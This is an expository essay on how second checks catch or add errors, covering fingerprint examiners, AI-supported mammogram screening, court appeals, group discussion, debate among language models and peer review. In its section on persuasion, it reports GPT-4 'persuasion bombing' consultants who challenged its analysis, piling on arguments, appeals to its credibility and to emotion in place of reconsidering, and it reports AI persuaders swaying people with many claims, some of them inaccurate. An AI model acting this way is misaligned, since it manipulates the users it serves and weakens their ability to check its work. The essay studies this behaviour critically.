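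The fingerprint figures show why a second verdict shouldn't simply replace the first. Out of 1,000 matching pairs, an examiner from the retested group would wrongly exclude about 63. By Ulery and colleagues' estimates, a second examiner who examined all 1,000 would disagree with about 51 of those exclusions but wrongly exclude about 52 of the other 937 pairs. Apart from rounding, the total number of wrong exclusions would stay the same.

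When a second judge's verdict replaces the first's and both judges have the same error rate, the second judge corrects as many errors as she introduces, however strongly their errors are correlated. The errors she corrects are the first judge's errors minus the ones they share, and the errors she introduces are her own minus those same shared errors. Replacing the first verdict therefore helps only if the second judge is more accurate, in which case she could have done the job alone.

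Two equally good examiners can still do better together because they disagree. In the example, both examiners wrongly exclude the same pair in only about 12 of the 1,000 cases, and in about 103 cases one excludes the pair and the other does not. If a third examiner, or the two going over the prints together, could settle all these disagreements correctly, false exclusions would fall from 63 to 12. The final error rate therefore depends on how well disagreements are settled, which no test of the examiners working alone measures.

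### Two readers for each mammogram

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (breast X-ray). According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then have to make the final decision. Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 70% to 72% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

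Most of the other cancers are found as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Not all of these are reading errors, because a tumour may have been invisible or absent at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found visible signs of cancer in 37, or 31%, though some of those signs may have been easier to see for someone looking for them.

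The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI program could take over some of the second reader's work. The program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 randomly assigned women. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

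| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but this could easily be chance, since the uncertainty ranged from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial ruled out a rise of 20% or more, which was its main aim.

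The higher share of cancers found at screening needs careful interpretation because 420 cancers were found in total in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other, though random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the rest may be slow-growing tumours that would have appeared later, some may never have caused harm, and chance may explain part of the difference. If the AI-supported group had also had 355 cancers in total, with the same 82 appearing between screenings, radiologists would have found 77% of them, not 80.5%. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel views the extra cancers optimistically because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

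The trial compared whole arrangements, so it can't show how much the second radiologist contributes or how much of the gain came from the risk scores. But some evidence suggests that the program and the radiologists miss different cancers, as one would want from a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian data, reports that the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. It gave lower scores to 13% of the cancers that screening had found, and under MASAI's rules only one radiologist would have read those mammograms. A high score doesn't guarantee that a radiologist will spot the tumour.

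Screening also shows that the condition for a useful check needs a further term when some errors are worse than others. Imagine a doctor who tells all 52,872 women in the control group that they are healthy. She is wrong in 355 cases. Double reading repairs 262 of these errors but also calls back roughly 750 women who have no cancer. If we only count errors, the screening programme does harm. Hardly anyone would count them that way, because further tests usually clear up a false alarm, while a missed cancer can kill. If one missed cancer is as bad as w false alarms, the condition becomes

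w · ed > (1 − e)f

With these numbers, double reading helps if w is more than about 3. For the same reason, fingerprint laboratories may want to verify identifications first, even though identifications are rarely wrong.

### Models that review their own answers

Having an AI model review its own answer costs developers almost nothing, so they would benefit greatly if it could act as its own second reader. The early evidence was discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer without outside information about whether it is right. The models struggled to correct their reasoning, and reviewing sometimes lowered their accuracy. In those cases the models must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

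*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that such failures depend on the set-up. Four models improved their answers on six sets of questions when the temperature was set to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word, and the instruction was unbiased. An instruction such as "find the mistake in your answer" presupposes a mistake and may lead a model to change a right answer, which raises f. The result is tentative because the researchers gave no error bars and did much of their analysis on one set of common-sense questions.

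Newer models often correct themselves partway through an answer, without a separate round of review. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by planting errors in a model's chain of reasoning on mathematical problems and letting it continue. Models often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by returning to correct reasoning without mentioning it. Even models without special training in reasoning could recover.

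This shows that models can detect some errors, so a blanket claim that they can't correct themselves is out of date. But a planted error is probably easier to catch than a natural one. If someone inserts "7 × 8 = 54" into the reasoning of a model that reliably multiplies 7 by 8, the error conflicts with what the model knows. When a model makes a mistake because it has misunderstood the problem, it may repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews its work. The experiment also tests only recovery from errors, and a model that often recovers might still change right answers to wrong ones when asked to reconsider them.

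The 2026 results described earlier are mixed in the same way. Models that judged their own answers over several rounds mostly introduced more errors than they corrected. The model that verified its mathematics with tools did so at rates that would improve a weak producer's answers but worsen a strong one's.

The harness, the software around a model, can test the model's code by running it rather than having the model assess it. The harness uses inputs for which someone has already worked out the right output. If every output matches, it leaves the program unchanged. Otherwise, it can give the model the input, the expected output and the actual one, and prompt another attempt. Like de Prony's supervisors, who had a separately calculated end value, the harness can detect an error without finding the faulty step.

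If the tests are right, a correct program passes and nobody changes it, so the false-correction rate is zero. The check then helps however good the producer is, provided it catches some errors and the model can sometimes fix them. In Reitich's experiment, a model that revised its own working programs broke 28 of 357. A harness that ran the same tests first and triggered a revision only after a failure would have left all 357 unchanged.

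Incomplete tests still let some wrong programs pass. If a test is wrong, the harness rejects correct programs, and the model may rewrite them until they match the mistake. An outside verifier therefore depends on whoever wrote the standard. Its advantage is that it can have information the model didn't use when writing the answer, whereas a model reviewing its own work has only what it already knew and whatever it notices on a second reading.

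### Appeals

A court system can't afford to have a second set of judges review every judgment, so it lets the losing party ask for review. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), Shavell, an economist of law, argued that this makes use of what litigants know. Someone who loses a case often has a good idea whether the judge got it wrong. If people who lost wrongly are more likely to appeal than people who lost rightly, the appeal court will see a small set of cases in which errors are common.

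Suppose trial judges decide 1,000 cases and get 100 wrong. If 80% of those who lost wrongly appeal and 5% of those who lost rightly do, the appeal court hears 80 + 45 = 125 cases. Of the decisions it reviews, 64% are wrong, compared with 10% overall. If it corrects 90% of the errors it hears, it removes 72 of the original 100. A court that picked cases at random would have to review 800 to remove as many.

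The saving depends on who appeals. In this example, 80% of wronged litigants appeal and the court corrects 90% of the errors it hears, so the detection rate is 72%. If only 10% appealed, the detection rate would fall to 9%, even with the same appeal judges.

Immigration courts in the United States offer a good test because their judges differ so much. If a judge orders an immigrant deported, the immigrant can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal court. In *The failure of immigration appeals*, Hausman (2016) asked whether these appeals even out the differences between strict and generous judges. He used an internal government database to follow cases through all three levels. According to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015), the database covered over two million cases from the early 1990s to 2014,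 and he restricted his study to people the government had not detained.

In some courts, an immigrant's chance of deportation varied by up to 40 percentage points depending on which judge they happened to get. If appeals corrected this, we would expect the Board of Immigration Appeals to overturn a larger share of deportation orders from strict judges than from lenient ones, but neither the Board nor the federal courts did so.

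Hausman traced the failure to how quickly judges decided cases and whether immigrants had lawyers. Strict judges tended to decide cases quickly. Within a single court, some judges let cases run up to two years longer on average than others, which gave immigrants more time to find a lawyer and apply to stay. Immigrants without lawyers almost never appealed. The Board therefore reviewed many orders from generous judges, in cases where the immigrants had lawyers, and few of the hasty orders in which a strict judge might have deported someone with a good claim.

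Appeals can correct errors without narrowing the gap between judges. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a strict judge wrongly deports 30 people in every 100 cases and a generous one wrongly deports 10. Of those wrongly deported, 20% have lawyers before the strict judge and 80% before the generous one. Only people with lawyers appeal, and half of their appeals succeed. The Board then corrects 3 of the strict judge's errors and 4 of the generous judge's. The gap grows from 20 people to 21, even though the Board treats both judges' cases the same way.

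The government can appeal too, and it always has lawyers. When it appealed, the Board was more likely to overturn the decisions of generous judges than those of strict ones, as one would expect from a working check. But the government appealed less than a tenth as often as immigrants did, so its appeals did little to even out the results.

As with the asylum figures, the records don't show whether the strict or the generous judges made more mistakes, but many mistakes went uncorrected either way. If the strict judges were right, appeals should have overturned more of the generous judges' decisions to let people stay, and the government rarely appealed those decisions.

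Access to lawyers still varies widely. The American Immigration Council's *Amidst Trump's Mass Deportation Campaign, Report Shows Access to Lawyers is Critical* reports that between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, judges ordered 62% of immigrants without a lawyer deported, compared with 27% of those who had one. Lawyers may not cause the whole difference. Hausman's evidence also predates changes to the system, including a rule on the Board's procedures that the government published in February 2026. CGRS, a refugee-rights centre at a law school in San Francisco, has asked the government to withdraw the rule.

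Hausman recommends that the government provide lawyers, simplify the forms and make it easier to challenge a judge who refuses to postpone a hearing. He also proposes that the Board review a random sample of cases, as the appeals body for Social Security benefits already does. A random sample gives up the saving that Shavell described, because most of its cases will be sound. But it includes people who don't know how to appeal. It would also give the Board a fairer estimate of each judge's error rate than appealed cases can, because the judge has helped to select those.

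### How review changes the person reviewed

So far, e has been the same whether or not anyone reviews the producer. But people who expect review may work differently. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell developed a model in which the possibility of an appeal improves a judge's first decision.

Suppose the right award in a damages case is $100,000, and an appeal costs each side $10,000. The judge sympathises with the defendant and would like to award $60,000. If she did, the claimant would appeal to gain the other $40,000, and the higher court would award $100,000. An award of $90,000 gets her closer to what she wants, because the claimant would not gain by appealing. The extra $10,000 would only cover the cost of his appeal.

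If the right decision is s and an appeal costs c, neither side will appeal against a decision between s − c and s + c. The judge chooses the decision she likes best within that range, so cheaper appeals bring her closer to the right one. Nobody appeals in this version of the model, but the possibility of appeal still improves decisions. A low number of reversals is therefore poor evidence that a check has no effect.

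Random inspection can have a similar effect, but it costs more because someone must carry out the inspections. It also needs heavy penalties. If inspectors review one decision in ten, a judge who gains G by deciding as she likes will go uncaught nine times out of ten, so the penalty must be at least 9G to deter her. In Shavell's comparison, either method can be better, depending on the costs and on how much each changes the judge's decisions.

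The model relies on the judge knowing when people will appeal. If she is unsure, some appeals happen, and a heavier penalty for reversal brings her decisions closer to the right one. If nobody can predict what the higher court will do, she aims at its average decision instead of the right decision in the case before her. If only one side can appeal, such as a person claiming a state benefit, the threat of appeal doesn't stop a judge from favouring that side.

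Shavell's model also helps to explain Hausman's results. Appealing is so costly for an immigrant without a lawyer that a judge can make a very wide range of decisions without prompting an appeal. The model treats this cost as fixed, but a judge can raise it by closing cases quickly, which leaves people less time to find lawyers. Strict judges could therefore escape both review and the threat of it.

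In Shavell's model, the judge knows the right answer but would prefer to give another. Many mistakes happen instead because the judge hasn't looked hard enough for the right answer. According to the economists Feess and Sarel, the usual assumption is that judges fear for their reputations and so take more care to avoid reversal. They add that Chopard and colleagues challenged this in 2014. Shavell also mentions a model by Gilat Levy in which judges provoke appeals to show off their talent.

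A small calculation shows why review could push effort either way. Let L be how much a judge minds if a wrong answer of hers stands, and r how much she minds if a reviewer corrects her. Without review, avoiding an error is worth L to her. If a reviewer catches a share d of errors and spoils nothing, avoiding one is worth

(1 − d)L + dr

Review gives a judge more reason to avoid errors only if a public reversal would upset her more (r) than an undetected injustice would (L). If she cares mainly that the right answer comes out in the end, she has less reason to be careful, because the reviewer will probably catch her mistakes. Unfortunately, this means that conscientious judges who don't resent being corrected have the most reason to relax. With L = 10 and a detection rate of 80%, the value of avoiding an error falls from 10 to 3.6 if r = 2, and rises to 14 if r = 15. A better reviewer strengthens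 whichever effect applies.

Few studies measure either effect directly. Hausman's results suggest that the threat of appeal was not enough to make strict and generous judges decide alike, but they don't show how the judges would have decided if nobody could appeal. The examiners in the fingerprint tests knew they were being tested, their results were anonymous, and their verdicts had no consequences. The researchers asked them to be as careful as they were in real cases, but nobody knows whether they were more or less careful than usual.

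The MASAI trial gives some indirect evidence about whether people work less carefully with AI. A radiologist who sees that the program has given an examination a low score might search it less carefully, or she might search it more carefully because she knows that no second radiologist will read it. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs without it and raised no more false alarms, so any loss of care was too small to cancel the benefits. A decline in how well they searched the rest of the image could still have been hidden if the program marked many tumours they would have missed.

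Such a decline would make tests of people working alone misleading. Suppose an examiner errs on 5% of cases in a test, and her laboratory adds a check that catches 80% of errors and introduces none. The laboratory would expect a final error rate of 1%. But if she takes less care because of the check and errs on 15% of cases, the final rate is 3%, which is lower than the 5% she would achieve alone but three times what the laboratory expected. For a judge who takes more care because her rulings can be reviewed, the same calculation would overestimate the final error rate.

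A laboratory could measure how much the expectation of review changes e by telling examiners in advance, for a randomly chosen half of cases, that a colleague will check their work. It would record each first verdict before anyone reviews it, then compare the two halves. Researchers could run a similar test on radiologists who use AI by mixing in old mammograms with known cancers that the program scored too low, and counting how many of those cancers the radiologists find with and without the score on the screen.

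## When discussion exposes errors and when it spreads them

A reviewer can often overrule the person whose work she checks, but in a discussion she has to convince him, and he can argue back. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), claim that people reason best in such exchanges, because they evolved the ability to reason mainly for arguing with one another.

### Biased speakers and strict listeners

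Their theory starts from a problem listeners face. Other people know useful things but are sometimes mistaken or dishonest. A listener can protect herself by trusting only competent, well-meaning speakers and by rejecting claims that conflict with what she already believes. But she will then also reject true claims that would have corrected her. A speaker can overcome this by starting from something she accepts and showing that his conclusion follows from it. She doesn't have to trust him if she can judge whether it follows.

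Someone who wants to convince others has little use for reasons against his own view, so he mostly looks for reasons in its favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias and usually treat it as a flaw. Mercier and Sperber think it does little harm if the listener disagrees, because she will look for the reasons he left out.

In early studies of argument, people who had to defend an opinion on a question such as why children fail at school rarely thought of objections to it. But when researchers presented mock jurors with a verdict other than their own, nearly all of them found arguments against it. Similarly, Trouche's participants rejected many of their own arguments when they mistook them for someone else's. People also judge arguments more carefully when they have something at stake. In 1979, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory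 exam. The students who would have to sit the exam were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replies that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people now also use it for reflection and important decisions. He may be right. A theory of how reasoning evolved can't show how many errors people catch by talking, so we have to look at groups that discussed questions with known answers.

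### The four-card problem

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"?

Many people choose E and 4. The E is right, because an odd number behind it would break the rule. But nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, which allows a consonant to have an even number. The other card to turn over is the 7, because a vowel behind it would break the rule. Only about 10% of people who work alone choose E and 7.

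In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 143 students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% solved it. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups solved it.

Mercier and Sperber explain such results by "truth wins", the rule that one member who understands the problem can convince the rest. That may not be enough to explain these figures. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, a group of five or six has only about a 40% chance of including a solver. But that 9% is just three students, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%, in which case about 80% of groups would include a solver.

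*DeliData* (2021), by Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, is a larger collection of discussions, in which 500 groups of two to five people discussed the puzzle in an online text chat. Everyone's answer was recorded before and after. After the discussion, 64% of the groups did better. In nearly 44% of the groups that ended with the correct answer, nobody had started with it. A group can therefore find the answer without a member who already knows it, because people who are each partly right can put it together. A member who starts with the correct answer doesn't always persuade the others, but she has a good chance because she can prove her point in a sentence: "Suppose there's an A behind the 7." Anyone who doubts her can check this without knowing anything else about her or about the cards.

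People discussing the puzzle don't seem to copy whoever appears cleverest. Intelligence correlates only moderately with solving it (0.33), and in transcripts, most people changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them.

However, people can learn the answer from one another without a friendly discussion. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion with auctions in which participants competed for money. The participants learned to solve the puzzle as well as people in discussion groups did, and could apply what they had learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs. Discussion may therefore help groups partly by pooling information and providing feedback, which a market among rivals can also do.

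### Facts that nobody mentions

Moshman later noted that groups can also be less rational than their members. A famous example comes from Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, who had students choose between candidates in a mock political caucus. They gave each member only part of the information, so that the best candidate looked worse than a rival to everyone. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a simplified version with two candidates, A and B, and three members, X, Y and Z:

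| Who knows the points | Points in favour of A | Points in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| All three members | a1 | b1, b2, b3 |
| Only X | a2 | none |
| Only Y | a3 | none |
| Only Z | a4 | none |

Together, the three members know four points in favour of A and three in favour of B. But each member knows only two of the points for A and all three for B, so if they vote without talking, B wins unanimously. Their errors are perfectly correlated, and they can correct them only by sharing what they know.

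In the experiment, groups whose members each had all the information chose the best candidate 83% of the time. Groups whose members each had only part of it did so less than a quarter of the time, even though they were free to tell one another everything they had read.

Stasser and Titus's explanation is partly statistical. If everyone who knows a fact mentions it with probability q, a fact that k people know will come up with probability

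1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose q is 0.3. A point that all three members know then has a 66% chance of coming up, while a point that only one knows has a 30% chance. For X to learn that A has more in his favour, Y must mention a3 and Z must mention a4. If they do so independently, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Even if everyone mentioned 70% of what they knew, the chance would be only 49%.

People also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may be given more than they can remember, and that they remember best what favours their first choice. Confirmation bias harms the decision here because nobody prefers A at the start, so nobody looks for the case for A.

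Discussion among people who already agree can strengthen a mistaken view even if no crucial fact is missing. Suppose three people lean towards the same view. Each knows two arguments for it that the others haven't heard, and all three know the same argument against it. After they talk, each knows six arguments for the view and one against, and nobody has had a reason to criticise the six. This is roughly how Mercier and Sperber explain group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded groups to adopt a more extreme form of the view they started with. When members disagree, discussion often brings their opinions closer together.

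Mercier and Sperber object to calling polarisation a law, because people who agree don't normally debate. But they acknowledge that juries and committees have to discuss a case even when everyone agrees, and these are the groups whose answers other people rely on. Polarisation doesn't always mean error, because a group that starts out right will also become more certain.

### What separates the two outcomes

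Like any other check, discussion helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. It helps in the card puzzle because a correct argument is easy to verify and a wrong one tends to fail when examined. If members can't tell good arguments from bad ones, they will move towards whichever answer has more supporters, or more confident supporters.

Groups do better even when they merely believe that a question has a demonstrable answer. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave students a murder mystery and told some groups that the evidence was sufficient to identify the culprit, and others that it might not be. When the members held different clues, the groups that expected a solution were more likely to find it. Presumably they kept looking for missing clues after the other groups had settled for an opinion.

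Real disagreement gives people a reason to bring up information that only they have. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of this research, reports that people share more of this information when members of their group disagree, or when they try to recall the relevant facts before a meeting.

This is one argument for having everyone write down their view before they hear anyone else's. Another is that it preserves disagreements that might vanish once a confident person has spoken, as in an information cascade. The card puzzle offers little evidence either way, since eight of the ten groups in Moshman and Geil's study that answered individually first succeeded, compared with seven of the ten that did not. But without a written record of people's initial views, nobody can tell afterwards whether the discussion corrected or misled them.

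### AI models that debate

Developers have tried to get the same benefits from language models. In the usual procedure, several models, or several copies of one model, first answer a question separately. Each then receives the others' responses and answers again. After a few rounds, a majority vote determines the final answer.

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues reported that debate between copies of ChatGPT raised accuracy from 67% to about 82% on arithmetic and from 77% to 85% on school mathematics. By 2024, other researchers were giving the models different roles and personas, or limiting which models could see one another's answers.

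These gains could have come from the debate or from the voting. A vote among several answers can beat a single answer without any debate, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when errors are not too strongly correlated. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by counting the votes both before and after the debate. The table gives their results for five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model from Alibaba. During the debate, every copy saw all the others' answers.

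| Questions | One copy alone | Vote, no debate | Two rounds of debate, then vote | Five rounds of debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| Average of seven sets | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

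On arithmetic, voting corrected almost every error, and debate then brought the errors back. Five copies that each make occasional mistakes will usually make them on different sums, so the majority is right. After reading one another's answers, the copies agree more often, and voting adds nothing when they already agree. On medicine and common sense, where the copies probably shared more of their mistakes, voting helped little and debate did slightly better.

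The results for Meta's Llama 3.1 were similar. A single copy got 62.0% right on average, the best of nine debating arrangements got 69.9%, and a plain vote without debate got 72.4%. Someone who compared only the first two figures would have credited debate with the improvement.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each model draws its answer from an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. In each round it receives five answers, including its own, and adds a ball for each. If the other models are equally good, on average three of the five answers will be right, which makes nine balls out of fifteen, still 60%. If four are right, the model's chance of answering correctly rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. On average the chance stays the same, however many rounds there are. Mathematicians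 call such a process a martingale.

This proof assumes that a ball for a right answer counts exactly as much as a ball for a wrong one, so the reasons behind the answers have no effect. Mercier and Sperber would reject that assumption. If it held for people, groups would gain nothing from discussing the card puzzle. The experiment is therefore more informative than the proof, and in it the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as it would if they responded only to how many copies gave each answer.

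To see what debate could achieve if the truth had an advantage, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any copy from changing a correct answer. After five rounds, average accuracy rose to 82.9%, well above that of the vote. This method can't be used in practice because it requires already knowing the answers. The researchers also tried using the majority answer in place of the key, for example by having each copy adopt it 30% of the time. These methods improved on ordinary debate, but on average none beat a simple vote taken before any debate.

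Debate may compare better with voting when the debaters are more capable or have different roles. With a larger version of Qwen, voting and the best debates both scored about 94% on school mathematics. When copies of the small model took on personas such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%. These differences amount to a few questions, and the personas all came from the same model. The tests don't show how today's strongest models would do.

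The method for settling a debate between models also affects the results. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), requiring consensus improved results by 2.8% on knowledge questions, while voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning problems. The paper also recommends that each model draft a solution before seeing any other, the same precaution that seems to help people.

Groups of language models are also a poor guide to how a human committee will behave. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) re-ran the 500 card-puzzle discussions with language models, which agreed more than the people had. Someone who took that agreement as a sign that the group had found the answer would be too confident.

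### When persuasion outruns truth

People increasingly discuss answers with the AI model that produced them. Ideally, a model whose analysis is questioned would find any mistake or defend its answer with good reasons. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to work on a business problem. When they challenged its analysis, GPT-4 produced more arguments instead of reconsidering, and appealed to its own credibility and the consultants' emotions. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, GPT-4 also sent large amounts of data and analysis that the consultants hadn't requested.

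Accounts of the study differ on its size. Ferrazzi and Smith mention 72 consultants in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, while Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* gives 244 consultants and 132 attempts to validate an answer. Perhaps only 72 of the 244 challenged the model. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the findings compromise the entire practice of having a human check an AI's work.

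That seems too strong. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, points out that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. Even if it had one, a model should defend its answer when the answer is right. To judge discussion as a check, we need to know how often a model backs down when it is wrong and how often it does so when it is right, and a count of persuasive replies doesn't measure either. Some models have the opposite fault and abandon right answers when someone asks them to look for a mistake. The study does show that a longer and more confident defence is no evidence that the answer held up under challenge, so a consultant who wants to know whether a figure is right should look it up.

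These accounts also don't make clear how often the consultants gave in. In a much larger study of how far AI models can move people's opinions, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to.

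The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further towards the policy than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

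The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims a persuader made accounted for 89% of the differences in how much people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so people were not simply responding to the true ones. They also couldn't tell when they were hearing falsehoods, since their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. These comparisons rely on an automated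 fact-checker, which will have made some mistakes, and they don't prove that adding claims causes people to change their minds.

Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing.

These results are evidence against a simple reading of Mercier and Sperber, that listeners reliably filter out bad arguments. Someone working on the card puzzle can test an argument using only the four cards in front of her. But a listener who hears 37 claims about housing or immigration in a quarter of an hour can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, but however strict she is, she can't test most of the claims or notice that a statistic is invented.

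But Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether discussion exposes errors. The policy questions had no known right answers, so nobody can say whether people moved towards the truth. Nobody argued the other side either, and an informed opponent might rebut a false statistic that a listener who knows little about housing can't.

A 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues suggests that debate between opponents can help people judge correctly, at least under controlled conditions. Two copies of a language model argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The question had a right answer, the debaters disagreed from the start, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story, so the judges could spot invented quotations without trusting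 either debater.

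## Peer review, replication and machine-checked proof

Someone who hears 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has no time to look them up, but a referee for a scientific journal can spend weeks on one paper and usually works in the same field as its author. Journals rely on two or three such referees to find mistakes before publication. Researchers have measured how many they find by planting errors in manuscripts and sending them out for review.

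### Errors planted in manuscripts

The best-known trial involved 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Sara Schroter and colleagues, who published the results in 2008, sent them three papers reporting medical trials, one after another, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper. Some then attended a workshop, others worked through a training package on their own, and a control group received no training. In the second paper, the trained groups found about three major errors and the control group about two.

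Older trials gave similar results. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent *BMJ* reviewers a paper with eight weaknesses, and the 221 who replied mentioned two on average. In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues tested about 200 reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal with a fictitious paper. The reviewers found roughly a third of its ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

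Several reviewers should find more errors than one reviewer does. If each independently found 29% of the errors, three would together find 1 − 0.71³, or 64%. But some errors are easier to spot than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones. Suppose a hypothetical paper has three obvious errors, which each reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing, and six subtle ones, which each has an 8% chance of noticing. One reviewer would still find 29% of the errors on average, or 2.6 of the nine, but three together would find only 47%, or 4.2.

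An editor can reject a paper without knowing all its errors. Schroter's reviewers most often noticed a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, which can ruin a medical trial by itself. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Review therefore probably stops more bad papers than one would expect from the 29%. It does less for the papers that get through, because an error nobody mentions stays in the text. Researchers can also send a rejected paper to another journal unchanged.

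### The same paper before two committees

These trials can't measure how often reviewers reject good work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence did this with 166 papers, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%). In 2021, Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

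Disagreement on 23% of the papers is substantial because the committees accepted fewer than a quarter of them. If each committee accepts 22.5%, then only the first committee accepts 11.5% of all papers, and only the second accepts another 11.5%. Each committee therefore rejects about half of the papers the other accepts. Two committees choosing papers at random at the same rate would disagree on 35%.

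The argument about asylum judges applies here too. If every paper had one right decision, each disagreement would mean that one committee was wrong, so their average error rate would be at least 11.5%. But a paper may not have one right decision, because a conference has limited room and reasonable people can differ about which of two sound papers is more interesting. Cortes and Lawrence later looked up citations of the 2014 papers and found that the reviewers' scores had no relation to citations among accepted papers, but some relation among rejected ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising good ones.

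### Replication

Referees read a paper but rarely repeat the experiment. After publication, other scientists may repeat it, or discover that its result doesn't hold when they try to build on it. These later checks resemble appeals, since researchers mostly retest findings they doubt or want to use. They also share the main weakness of appeals, because most papers are never retested.

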